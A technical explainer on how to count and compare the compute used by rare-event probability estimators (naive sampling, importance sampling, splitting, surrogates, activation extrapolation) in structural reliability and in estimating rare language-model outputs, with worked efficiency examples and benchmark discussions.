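# Counting compute when comparing rare-event estimators: limit-state calls, forward passes, gradients and FLOPs

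## Rare-event estimators and what they spend

A rare-event estimator is an algorithm for estimating a very small probability, from one in a thousand to one in many billions, with a limited amount of computation. Structural engineers use them to estimate how often a bridge or a tall building would fail under random loads. In the last few years researchers have applied them to language models, where an output can be rare in any single conversation and still common across a large user base. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$ could appear thousands of times daily.

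The simplest estimator runs the system many times and counts how often the event occurs. Every other estimator is meant to reach the same accuracy with less computation, and checking whether it does requires a definition of "less computation". An accounting rule provides one by specifying which operations count, how much weight each gets, and how many target events the total covers. Engineers have mostly just counted simulation runs. That is harder to justify for language models, because gradients, long prompts and work shared between targets all change the amount of computation.

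### One task in two settings

In structural reliability the inputs are random quantities such as loads and material strengths, collected in a vector $X$ with a known probability distribution. A performance function $g$ (engineers also say limit-state function) turns those inputs into a single number. By the convention that Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) follow in *Active learning for structural reliability*, the structure fails when that number is zero or less, and the quantity to estimate is

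$$P_f = \Pr[\,g(X) \le 0\,].$$

Others, including Beck and Zuev (2015) in *Rare Event Simulation*, define failure as a response that exceeds a threshold $b$. The two definitions agree if $g$ is set to $b$ minus the peak response, except when the peak equals $b$. Evaluating $g$ usually means running a finite element model, a simulation that divides the structure into many small pieces. One run may take hours or even days, according to Sudret (2012) in *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification*. He treats the simulation as a black box, so the analyst sees only the response to each input.

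The language model version comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A language model reads a prompt as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit as the output, so the model itself involves no chance. The randomness is in the prompt, which they draw from a specified distribution, for instance random strings of hexadecimal characters. They then ask how often a given target token $t$ comes out on top. Writing $M_i(x)$ for the logit of token $i$ on prompt $x$, one can define

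$$g_t(x) = \max_{i \ne t} M_i(x) - M_t(x),$$

which falls below zero exactly when $t$ wins. In this form the task is a reliability problem like the bridge.

Some practical differences affect how much compute an estimator needs. A small language model runs in a small fraction of a second. An estimator can also use the model's gradients and its activations, the numbers it computes at intermediate layers. One run produces the logits of all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, so it evaluates $g_t$ for every possible target at once.

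Liu and colleagues study a second language model setting, in which the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from the model's sampling of a reply. Each sample is a whole text, which the model generates one token at a time.

### Calls, passes and FLOPs

A call is one evaluation of the performance function, or of the model, on one input. For a neural network, the basic call is a forward pass, one run from input to output. A backward pass is extra computation after a forward pass that produces gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. Some estimators need only the input gradient, taken with respect to the prompt, while others train a network and need gradients for its weights.

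A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Conventions differ on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one FLOP or two. The last step in Wu and Hilton's models multiplies a vector of 512 numbers by a matrix with 512 rows and 48,262 columns. That step takes about 25 million FLOPs if each multiplication and addition pair counts as one, and 49 million if it counts as two.

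Even "call" is an imprecise unit of compute. Wu and Hilton gave each of their estimators a budget of roughly $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model calls. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the same work, states the budget as roughly $2^{16}$ forward passes. The two descriptions are equivalent for an estimator that only runs the model forwards. An estimator that also takes a gradient at every sample needs additional backward passes, which neither description shows.

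### What naive sampling costs

Naive sampling draws $N$ inputs from the original distribution, counts how often the event happens, and divides by $N$. Each draw contributes 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent draws brings the variance down to $p(1-p)/N$. The relative error $\delta$ is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value $p$:

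$$\delta = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Solving for $N$ gives about $1/(p\,\delta^2)$ samples. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and a 10% error, that is $10^6 \times 100 = 10^8$ samples. Sudret's equivalent rule of thumb is that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ takes about $10^{r+2}$ simulations. If each simulation takes an hour, $10^8$ runs on one machine would take more than 11,000 years.

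The product $Np$ is the expected number of hits, so the relative error depends on hits alone. A hundred hits give a relative error of 10%, and ten give about 32%. Published sample counts for the same probability can therefore differ. Liu and colleagues say that an event of probability $10^{-5}$ may need on the order of $10^6$ samples, which corresponds to ten hits, while Sudret's rule gives $10^7$, which corresponds to a hundred. Sampling error also limits the accuracy of the reference probabilities used to test estimators. Wu and Hilton obtained theirs from $2^{32}$ random prompts, over four billion. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a target with probability $10^{-9}$ gets about four hits from that many, for a relative error of about 48%.

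With far fewer than $1/p$ samples, naive sampling almost always returns exactly zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Beck and Zuev stress, however, that its accuracy does not depend on the number of input variables or the shape of the failure region. It also needs no gradients or fitting, and in the language model setting one batch of runs can be used for every target token. It is the usual baseline because its compute is easy to state under any accounting rule.

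### Four ways to need fewer samples

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the event is common, and multiplies each hit by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under $q$. This reweighting keeps the average correct if $q$ covers every part of the failure region. Beck and Zuev show that the ideal $q$ is the original distribution restricted to that region. A single sample from it would give the exact answer, but writing it down requires the probability being estimated. Real methods therefore use calls for the samples and additional compute to find a decent $q$. Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) takes a gradient at each sample to find which prompt tokens raise the target's logit, and starts afresh for every target. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*,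 work with fixed prompts and train an altered copy of the language model to serve as $q$, so they use a good part of their compute before drawing the first useful sample. For one family of events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, they report an average efficiency gain of over 800 times against naive sampling, counting both training and sampling.

Splitting, in its engineering form subset simulation, writes a small probability $p$ as a product of larger ones, so $10^{-6}$ becomes six factors of one in ten. The algorithm runs an initial batch of samples, keeps the tenth that came closest to failure, and grows the batch back to full size with random moves from the survivors, rejecting any move that falls back behind the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. Most of its compute goes to limit-state calls, since it must evaluate a candidate move before it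 can reject it. Beck and Zuev find that its squared error grows roughly like the square of $\ln(1/p)$, compared with $1/p$ for naive sampling. At $p = 10^{-6}$ their formula gives about 130,000 samples for a 10% error, some 800 times fewer than naive sampling. The advantage grows as $p$ shrinks. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) works through a case with $p = 1.27 \times 10^{-10}$, where runs of about 30,000 samples each gave estimates that averaged $1.18 \times 10^{-10}$ over a hundred repetitions. Single runs scattered by 74%, but naive sampling would need about 14 billion samples to match that scatter.

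In splitting, a sample can be only part of a run. When the system evolves over time, the algorithm can copy a promising trajectory partway through and simulate only the remainder. Liu and colleagues do this with text. They pause a batch of partly written replies at intervals, duplicate some, drop others, and let the original model continue. Their method trains nothing, but it uses the model's internal representations to decide which replies look promising. To judge how much compute such a method uses, one needs to know how much text it generated as well as how many replies it finished.

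Surrogate models replace a slow performance function with a fast approximation, such as a polynomial or a Gaussian process (a statistical interpolator that also estimates its own uncertainty). They are useful because even the more advanced sampling methods take a thousand to ten thousand model runs, according to Moustapha and colleagues, which is too many if each run takes hours. In the active learning variant that they survey, the analyst starts with a few tens of true runs, fits the surrogate, uses it to estimate the failure probability, and then picks the next true run where it should improve that estimate most, repeating until the estimate settles. The total compute includes a small number of true calls, repeated fitting, and a great many surrogate evaluations. A comparison can safely leave out the last two when a call takes a day, but if a call takes a millisecond, the fitting could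 easily take more compute than the calls it saves.

Extrapolation from internal activations runs the model on ordinary random prompts, stores the activations, and infers the tail of their distribution. It can need far fewer samples than direct sampling when a rare event requires several independent events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an idealised example: if a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with probability $10^{-6}$, then roughly $3 \times 10^6$ samples suffice to estimate the three probabilities, whereas sampling the conjunction directly would take about $10^{18}$. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the idea to the activations just before the final matrix. It splits each stored activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines every first part with every second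 part, so that $2^{16}$ forward passes yield $2^{32}$ synthetic samples. Sorting makes it unnecessary to go through the pairs one by one. QLD takes no gradients of the model, and the same stored activations serve all targets, so each further target requires only arithmetic on them. However, uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, and Wu and Hilton found that QLD's accuracy levelled off when they gave it many more samples.

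### When the units disagree

The compute count for Parulekar and Liu's estimator depends heavily on whether it includes setup. The estimator is a splitting method that moves through activations instead of prompts. It collects activations with 65,536 forward passes, once for each model and prompt distribution, and reuses them for every target. Each new target then needs no full forward or backward pass. ITGIS, on Wu and Hilton's budget, needs 65,536 new samples for each target, with gradients.

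Yet the splitting method does a great deal of arithmetic. At each level it proposes 900 moves for each of 2,000 points, which makes 1.8 million evaluations, and each one requires a multiplication by the large final matrix. Parulekar and Liu's totals come to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs per target, against $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ for the two importance sampling methods on the two-layer model, although their figure for ITGIS leaves out the backward passes. The splitting method was also three to seven times slower in elapsed time.

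One could object that each of those 1.8 million evaluations is a call, since it computes the performance function from an activation. The splitting method would then lose on calls as well, and the definition of "call" would determine the result before anyone looked at accuracy. But suppose both sides count only full runs of the model as calls. If method A then uses fewer calls and method B uses fewer FLOPs, which is more efficient?

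## Combining error and cost in one comparison

Counting calls or FLOPs isn't enough to compare two methods, because the method that uses fewer may also be less accurate. In a fair comparison, both methods get the same budget, counted by the same rule, and are compared on their error.

### Work-normalised variance

Suppose one run of an estimator costs $c$ and returns an estimate of $p$ with variance $v$. Suppose also that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to $p$. A run here is the smallest piece of work that one can repeat independently. In naive or importance sampling that is a single sample, and in splitting it is the whole algorithm from the first batch to the last threshold. A budget $C$ pays for $C/c$ runs. Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the variance by $n$, so the final variance is

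$$\frac{v}{C/c} = \frac{v\,c}{C}.$$

Every method in the comparison has the same $C$, so the best method is the one with the lowest product $vc$, the work-normalised variance. The formula also shows that reducing the variance to $\epsilon^2$ takes $vc/\epsilon^2$ of compute, as Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2024) show in *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?*. The number of runs must be whole, but according to *On the effective dimension and multilevel Monte Carlo* (2021), rounding up adds at most the compute of one run.

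Hammersley and Morton wrote in *A new Monte Carlo technique* (1956) that efficiency is inversely proportional to the variance of the final estimate times the labour of obtaining it. In one of their examples, a better sampling scheme cut the variance by a factor of four million for sixteen times the labour, a gain of 250,000. Hammersley and Handscomb repeated this rule in their 1964 book, and Glynn and Whitt supported it with a limit theorem in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (1992). Glynn and Whitt started from a broader definition of efficiency that also counts the loss from acting on a wrong estimate. This broader efficiency is rarely possible to calculate for a given budget, but it leads to the simpler rule as the budget grows. The rule is therefore most trustworthy when the budget covers many runs.

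If the cost varies from run to run, $c$ is the expected cost. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, call this standard practice but warn that it can mislead when run times are very uneven. In the extreme case, a fixed budget will probably run out before one run has finished.

For rare events the variance needs a scale, since an error of $10^{-8}$ is trivial if $p$ is $10^{-3}$ and enormous if $p$ is $10^{-9}$. Dividing by $p^2$ gives the relative variance $r = v/p^2$, and the figure to compare becomes

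$$r\,c = \frac{v\,c}{p^2}.$$

Huang (2013), in *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization*, calls this the relative time variance product and measures $c$ in seconds. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) applies the same kind of criterion to splitting methods because averaging over more independent runs of the full algorithm does not change its value. One can therefore compare a result from a single run with a result averaged over ten.

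At $p = 1.27 \times 10^{-10}$, this measure is $0.74^2 \times 30{,}000 \approx 16{,}400$ for the subset simulation runs and $1/p \approx 7.9$ billion for naive sampling. Subset simulation is therefore about 480,000 times more efficient, if calls are the right unit.

### The break-even cost ratio

Estimator B beats estimator A when $r_B c_B < r_A c_A$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{c_B}{c_A} < \frac{r_A}{r_B}.$$

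The right-hand side is the break-even ratio of compute per run. B is more efficient if the compute for one of its runs, divided by the compute for one of A's, is below this ratio. As an invented example, suppose A has a relative variance of 400 per run and needs one forward pass. B has a relative variance of 180 per run but also needs a gradient, so each run might take as much compute as 2 or 3 forward passes, depending on which gradients it computes. If we count only calls, a run of either estimator counts as 1.

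| Estimator | Relative variance per run | Price per run | Product | Budget for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 | 400 | 40,000 |
| B, gradient free | 180 | 1 | 180 | 18,000 |
| B, run priced at 2 | 180 | 2 | 360 | 36,000 |
| B, run priced at 3 | 180 | 3 | 540 | 54,000 |

The break-even ratio is $r_A/r_B = 400/180 \approx 2.2$, so B beats A at a compute weight of 1 or 2 and loses at 3. The three rows for B have the same algorithm and estimates and differ only in this weight, which the accounting rule sets. The ratio comes from the experiment, so readers can apply their own weight if a paper reports it.

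If A uses fewer calls and B uses fewer FLOPs, the product calculated with calls can rank the methods differently from the product calculated with FLOPs, and both rankings can be correct. Which ranking matters depends on which resource is scarce. Wang and colleagues contrast a user who rents processors, and so pays for the total computation, with one who needs the answer urgently and cares about completion time. They find that unbiased methods usually finish sooner than biased ones when many processors share the work, but don't necessarily save much total computation.

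The accounting rule can also affect a method's settings. *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions* (2024) uses work-normalised variance, with work counted in random draws, to study how many draws its estimators should make on average. The bound on the variance becomes very large if they make too few draws, while the extra work outweighs the gain in accuracy if they make too many. The best setting when work is counted in draws may not be the best when it is counted in FLOPs, so a method tuned under one rule may look worse than it should under another.

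### Bias and the size of the budget

The derivation assumed an unbiased estimator. If the estimates are off by a fixed fraction $\beta$ of $p$ on average, the mean squared relative error is

$$\beta^2 + \frac{r\,c}{C}.$$

More budget shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. Suppose a biased method has $\beta = 0.05$, a relative variance of 40 and a price of 1, and competes with estimator A from the table. With a budget of 10,000, A has a typical error of 20% and the biased method about 8%. With a budget of one million, A is down to 2%, while the biased method is stuck at 5%. They draw level where the advantage in variance equals the squared bias:

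$$C^* = \frac{r_A c_A - r_{\text{biased}}\, c_{\text{biased}}}{\beta^2} = \frac{400 - 40}{0.0025} = 144{,}000.$$

By work-normalised variance alone, the biased method would look ten times better at every budget. But it cannot reach a 3% error, whereas A does so at a budget of about 444,000. A comparison at one budget cannot show that the two methods' error curves cross. QLD is a real method that behaves like this. Its accuracy levelled off as Wu and Hilton gave it more samples.

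Some bias can be worth accepting when it saves computation. In *Austerity in MCMC Land*, Korattikara, Chen and Welling (2013) deliberately introduce bias into Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples by a random walk and decides at each step whether to accept a proposed move. The exact decision requires a pass over the whole dataset. Their approximate decision starts with a small part of the data and uses more only until the answer is clear enough. The walk then converges to a slightly wrong distribution, but it produces many more samples in the same time. A tolerance setting controls the size of the bias, and its best value depends on the time available, falling to zero if time is unlimited.

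Some bias shrinks with more computation if the computation goes into longer runs. A random walk that starts far from its target distribution is biased at first, but the bias falls as the walk continues. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the bias depends on the number of steps per run, while adding independent runs reduces only the variance. A thousand short runs can therefore have the same bias as one short run, and using the same compute for ten long runs might give a better estimate.

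### When the measured variance is wrong

In practice, one has to estimate $r$ from the same samples used to estimate $p$. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that in rare-event work the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the probability. Comparing two estimators empirically may therefore take a huge number of runs, even when both estimate $p$ well. When the two are close, a modest error in the relative variance can change which one comes out ahead. If B's true relative variance were 216 instead of 180, the break-even ratio would fall to about 1.85, and B would lose at a compute ratio of 2.

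The usual formula for the variance of an average, $\sigma^2/N$, gives too small a value when the samples are correlated. Korattikara and colleagues give the variance of an average of $N$ samples from a random walk as approximately $\sigma^2 \tau / N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one sample and $\tau$, the autocorrelation time, is roughly the number of steps between effectively independent samples. If $\tau$ is 10, then 65,536 samples are equivalent to about 6,550 independent ones, and the usual formula understates the variance tenfold. Splitting has this problem because it grows each batch by moving away from a few survivors. The safest remedy is to repeat the entire algorithm independently and measure the spread of the final answers, though this multiplies the compute the experiment needs.

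Errors in importance sampling can be harder to detect. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe a sampler that often reaches the failure region, with moderate weights, but has not yet visited the most probable part of it, so the estimate is too low even though the sample variance looks fine.

As an invented example, let $p = 10^{-6}$ and let the failure region have two parts. The first part holds a tenth of the failure probability and receives half of the sampler's draws. The second holds the other nine tenths but receives only one draw in 100,000 on average. A run of 1,000 draws has a 99% chance of missing the second part. The estimate is then near $10^{-7}$, ten times too small, and the measured relative variance is about 1, while the true relative variance is about 81,000. Naive sampling has a relative variance of a million,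 so the sampler improves on it by a factor of about 12, but the factor calculated from the measured variance would be a million.

Collecting samples until the measured variance is small does not help much. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the measured variance will very probably be below that tolerance. Some problems need more samples than that, so the test is unsound. The proof allows this sample size to be astronomically large, but the paper also gives a small example with a known answer, in which the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one sample to a million and did not reflect the actual error.

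They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and trusting the result only if that average is small, say below 1%. This is better but can still fail, as in their counterexample, where one rarely drawn point carries half the probability. A common alternative is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted samples the weighted ones are worth. It has a similar weakness, and *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) treats a low value as a sign of trouble without taking a high value as proof that the estimate is reliable.

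Even the true variance can give the wrong ranking. Choi and Glynn consider an event that can happen in two ways, one far more likely than the other. An importance sampler aimed at the likelier way can have infinite variance because of the less likely one, so naive sampling looks better if only variance is compared. In practice the importance sampler often does better, since the less likely way adds almost nothing to the probability. They conclude that the better estimator can depend on the budget and the desired accuracy.

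When a trustworthy reference probability exists, it is better to measure squared error against it over repeated runs, because this captures bias as well as variance. For example, the *Scoring Model* for WhestBench, a current contest, multiplies mean squared error by the share of a FLOP budget spent, with a floor on the discount.

### Setup and several targets

The comparison so far assumes that all compute goes into runs. Many methods also need setup, such as training a sampler or collecting activations, which takes the same compute however many runs follow. If setup takes $S$ out of a total budget $C$, the variance term becomes $rc/(C - S)$. Suppose a trained sampler has $S = 20{,}000$, a relative variance of $r = 10$ and compute per run of $c = 1$. With a budget of 20,000, setup uses all the compute and the sampler produces no estimate, while estimator A already has an error of 14%. With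 25,000, the trained sampler's error is 4.5% and A's is 12.6%. The better estimator again depends on the budget, even though bias plays no part in this example.

Setup matters less if several target events can use it. For $T$ targets the total is

$$\text{total cost} = \text{shared cost} + T \times \text{per-target cost}.$$

A fair comparison should count the compute each method needs per target to reach the same accuracy, which is $rc/\delta^2$ for an unbiased method with relative error $\delta$. Consider one method that uses 60,000 units of shared compute plus 2,000 per target, and another that has no setup and uses 10,000 per target.

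| Targets | With setup | Without setup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 74,000 | 70,000 |
| 8 | 76,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 260,000 | 1,000,000 |

The lines cross at $60{,}000/(10{,}000 - 2{,}000) = 7.5$ targets. The method with setup uses about six times as much compute as the other for one target, and about a quarter as much for a hundred. A benchmark with hundreds of targets will therefore favour the method with setup, but that result doesn't apply to someone studying one particular failure.

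As the number of targets grows, the method that needs more shared compute can end up using less in total only if it also needs less compute per target. Whether it does can depend on the unit. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method needs no new forward passes for each further target but many FLOPs, so with enough targets it may use less in total than another method when we count forward passes, but never when we count FLOPs.

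Sharing also correlates the errors, because if every target relies on the same stored samples, an unlucky batch can push many estimates off at once. An average error over 500 targets is then less certain than it would be with 500 independent sets of samples. Repeating only the per-target work will not reveal this extra uncertainty, so the repeats have to include the setup, which adds its compute each time.

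## Counting calls to the performance function in structural reliability

Structural engineers usually measure an estimator's compute by the number of calls it makes to the performance function. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (2010) describes an analyst who may evaluate the function $N$ times, choosing each input in light of the earlier results, to minimize the expected squared error at the end. This formulation omits computer time because one call can take much longer than everything else. If a finite element run takes an hour and refitting a surrogate takes a second, ignoring the refit changes the total by less than 0.03%. A call count also does not depend on the computer or the programming language, so engineers can compare results from different laboratories.

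### When calls are a fair measure

A call count is a fair measure of compute if all calls take about the same time, the calls make up nearly all of the computation, and the count includes the work of computing any gradients.

Calls to the performance function sometimes take far more compute than the rest of the method. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025) trains surrogates for a simulation of contact between rough surfaces. On average, one simulation run takes longer than training and evaluating one surrogate. Including the search for good settings, the surrogate's own compute equals about 14 simulation runs, while generating its training data took 15,878 runs.

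Calls may not all take the same time. Many simulations use iterative solvers, which need more steps for some inputs than for others and sometimes fail to converge. The Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019's *Challenge problems* warns entrants that some of its functions may return no number for this reason. A run that does not converge still uses computer time. If the slow inputs are near failure, a rare-event method will need more time per call than naive sampling, because it concentrates its calls there.

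Gradients are easy to count if the analyst computes them by finite differences, changing one variable at a time and rerunning the simulation. With $n$ variables this takes $n + 1$ calls, all included in the call count. Some solvers can return a gradient along with the response, and the call count then leaves out the extra work of computing it.

*Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, no algorithm with $n$ calls to the performance function can achieve a better error rate than the algorithm it proposes. That algorithm must also compute the probability that the input falls in each of a series of small cubes, and the theorem does not bound the amount of computation this takes.

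### A benchmark of 39 strategies

Moustapha and colleagues used call counts to compare 39 active learning strategies. Of these, 36 are the $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3$ combinations of a surrogate, a sampling method, a learning function and a stopping rule. The surrogate is either Kriging, the engineers' name for a Gaussian process, or PC-Kriging, which adds a polynomial trend. Naive sampling, subset simulation or importance sampling then estimates the failure probability on the surrogate. The learning function picks the input for the next true call. The simpler of the two, $U$, divides the absolute value of the surrogate's prediction at an input by the predicted standard deviation. A low $U$ means that the surrogate could easily be wrong about whether the structure fails there. The strategy stops when the estimate has settled, when its error bounds are narrow, or when both conditions hold.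 The other three strategies use a purely polynomial surrogate.

They applied every strategy to 20 problems with 2 to 100 input variables and failure probabilities from about 3% down to about $10^{-7}$. With 15 repetitions, that makes 11,700 analyses. Two baselines without surrogates, subset simulation and importance sampling, bring the total to 12,300. (The true number is slightly lower, because they repeated the 100-variable problem only ten times.)

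They measured accuracy on the reliability index $\beta$, which engineers often use in place of the failure probability $P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If a run missed the reference $\beta$ by more than 5%, they put it last in the ranking by calls, so that a strategy could not win by stopping too early. This tolerance is generous for the probability itself, allowing an error of about 20% for the most common event in the set and about a factor of four in either direction for the rarest.

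For each problem and repetition, they found the smallest number of calls among the accurate runs. They recorded how often each strategy came within two, three and five times that number, and ranked the strategies by how often they came within three times it. The two baselines ranked last. The top strategy combined PC-Kriging with subset simulation, the second learning function (expected feasibility), and the rule that stops once the estimate settles. It came within twice the smallest number of calls in 69% of cases and within five times in 88%.

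When they ranked by error instead, PC-Kriging with subset simulation still came first, but with $U$ and the stricter combined stopping rule. The baselines did better on this ranking, though more than half of the surrogate strategies still beat them. No strategy was best on every problem.

The baselines did poorly on calls partly because of their settings. A surrogate strategy for a problem with $M$ variables started with $2M$ calls or 10, whichever was larger, and could add at most $100 + 10M$, so its limit was 130 calls for two variables and 580 for forty. Subset simulation used 1,000 samples at each level, and importance sampling used 1,000 after a search for the most probable failure point. On 19 of the 20 problems, therefore, both baselines had to use at least as many calls as any surrogate run.

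A smaller baseline might have done much better. For a flat failure boundary at $\beta = 3$ and an importance sampler centred on the most probable failure point, the relative variance of one sample is about 3.4, so 100 samples estimate the probability with a standard error of about 18%. The 5% tolerance on $\beta$ allows errors in the probability from about −40% to +62%, so most such runs would pass. Curved boundaries and separate failure regions would be harder, and finding the most probable failure point also requires calls.

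Moustapha and colleagues also ranked the strategies by the relative error in $\beta$ multiplied by the number of calls, and the baselines again took the last two places. Because this measure uses the error instead of its square, it penalises a sampler for running longer, which work-normalised variance does not.

Cheng, Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, do use the squared error, including bias, multiplied by the total number of calls. They compare subset simulation with a sampler that looks for the failure boundary along chosen directions from the centre of the input space. The original version of this sampler can find only one boundary crossing in each direction, while their enhanced version can find several. On a two-variable problem with several failure regions and $P_f = 3.71 \times 10^{-5}$, 300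 repetitions gave these averages:

| Method | Calls | Estimate of $P_f$ | Efficiency relative to naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 5,232 | $3.66 \times 10^{-5}$ | 38 |
| Original directional sampler | 1,249 | $5.09 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.9 |
| Enhanced directional sampler | 3,491 | $3.77 \times 10^{-5}$ | 255 |

The original sampler used the fewest calls but had the lowest efficiency because its estimate was about seven times too small. The enhanced version fits a small Kriging model along each direction to find the crossings, and the efficiency figure does not include the fitting time.

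### Time spent outside the calls

Moustapha and colleagues ran subset simulation on a surrogate with 100,000 surrogate evaluations per level, a setting they call "overkill". They acknowledge that this takes more time, especially with Kriging, but expect the extra time to be marginal compared with a finite element run.

Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, published run times for a similar procedure. After every true call, they refit a Gaussian process, estimate the failure probability from $10^7$ surrogate evaluations, and search a million candidate inputs for the next call. A run with a budget of 200 calls took 25 to 30 minutes with conventional learning functions and 30 to 40 minutes with the ones they propose. A more elaborate rule, which predicts how each candidate would change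 the surrogate, took three hours. The test functions are formulas that evaluate almost instantly, so nearly all of this time was spent fitting and evaluating the surrogate.

To see when such overhead matters, suppose a surrogate method needs 100 calls and 10 minutes of fitting, while a sampler reaches the same accuracy with 5,000 calls and negligible other work. If a call takes $t$ seconds, they need equal time when

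$$100t + 600 = 5{,}000t, \qquad t = \frac{600}{4{,}900} \approx 0.12 \text{ seconds}.$$

The surrogate method loses if a call takes less than 0.12 seconds.

| Time per call | Surrogate method | Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 0.12 seconds | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 second | 12 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 5,000 hours |

The break-even time per call is the extra overhead divided by the number of calls saved. The same formula applies when comparing two surrogate methods. Moran and Morato's three-hour rule takes about two and a half hours longer than a conventional one. If it saved 20 calls, each call would have to take more than seven minutes for the rule to save time overall.

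The published break-even times vary widely. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) objects that counting evaluations "hides the surrogate's own cost". In its experiments, training the surrogate once saves about 8 evaluations with 4 variables and 36 with 16. The surrogate saves time overall once an evaluation takes more than about 12 to 17 milliseconds, depending on the number of variables. The benchmark formulas take 5.5 microseconds to evaluate, so the surrogate methods were far slower in elapsed time even where they used far fewer evaluations. *ALABI* (2026), which uses a Gaussian process for Bayesian inference, reports speedups of 10 to 1,000 times for models that take about a second or more per evaluation.

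Even a simulation that takes two minutes may not account for most of the computing time. In *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026), one simulation of a wheel design takes about 114 seconds. Testing a design takes 131 seconds in total if it comes from a preset pattern and 310 if the surrogate chose it, because the program then refits a Gaussian process after every run. Both count as one call, but the second takes 2.4 times as long. The project ran 1,200 preset designs and 800 chosen ones. The time for a standard Gaussian process fit grows with the cube of the number of stored runs, so a surrogate with 50 stored runs would add far less time.

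The type of surrogate also affects computer time. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) found that a Kriging-based approach took two to three orders of magnitude more computer time than the alternatives it proposes. With a million Monte Carlo samples, Kriging took between about 104 and 617 seconds on average. That difference is large compared with a one-second simulation but trivial compared with one that takes a day.

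The ranking can also stay the same when the unit changes. *MLMC-based Resource Adequacy Assessment with Active Learning Trained Surrogate Models* (2025) studies whether a power system has enough capacity to meet demand. It compares surrogates trained on actively chosen examples with surrogates trained on random ones. Active learning did better whether the comparison was by number of examples or by total training time, which includes generating and labelling the data.

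### Calls that must run one after another

A call count is the same whether the calls run in parallel or in sequence. Naive sampling can use as many machines as are available, because no draw depends on another. Active learning in its basic form makes one call at a time, because each result helps to choose the next call. In the worked example, if the sampler's calls are independent, 50 machines would finish all 5,000 in the time one machine takes to make 100. The surrogate method's 100 sequential calls take just as long, and it also needs 10 minutes for fitting. The sampler therefore finishes first however slow the simulation is, although it uses up to 50 times as much machine time.

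Subset simulation falls between these extremes. Suppose a call takes an hour, 100 machines are available, and the failure probability is about one in a thousand. With 1,000 samples per level, the first level takes ten hours. Each of the next two levels extends 100 random walks by nine steps, which takes nine hours if every walk has its own machine. The whole run makes 2,800 calls in 28 hours. An active learning run with ten initial calls and 90 sequential ones makes 100 calls but takes 91 hours. The active learning run may well give a more accurate answer, but subset simulation is better for an engineer who needs a rough estimate within a day and a half.

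Active learning can reduce the delay by choosing several inputs per round. *Sequential design of computer experiments* notes that engineers may prefer such methods when they can run several simulations in parallel. With ten inputs per round, the 90 sequential calls become nine rounds, and the run takes ten hours. But the method chooses all ten inputs before any of their results are available, so it may need more calls in total. Moustapha and colleagues did not test this option, so their benchmark's ranking applies to strategies that add one call at a time.

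### What counts as one call in a system

A structure can often fail in several ways, each with its own performance function. One "call" might mean a simulation that returns the values of all these functions, or an evaluation of only one. In *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning*, Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues (2023) fit a separate surrogate to each function and make new calls only to the functions that matter most for system failure. They count each evaluation of a single function as one call.

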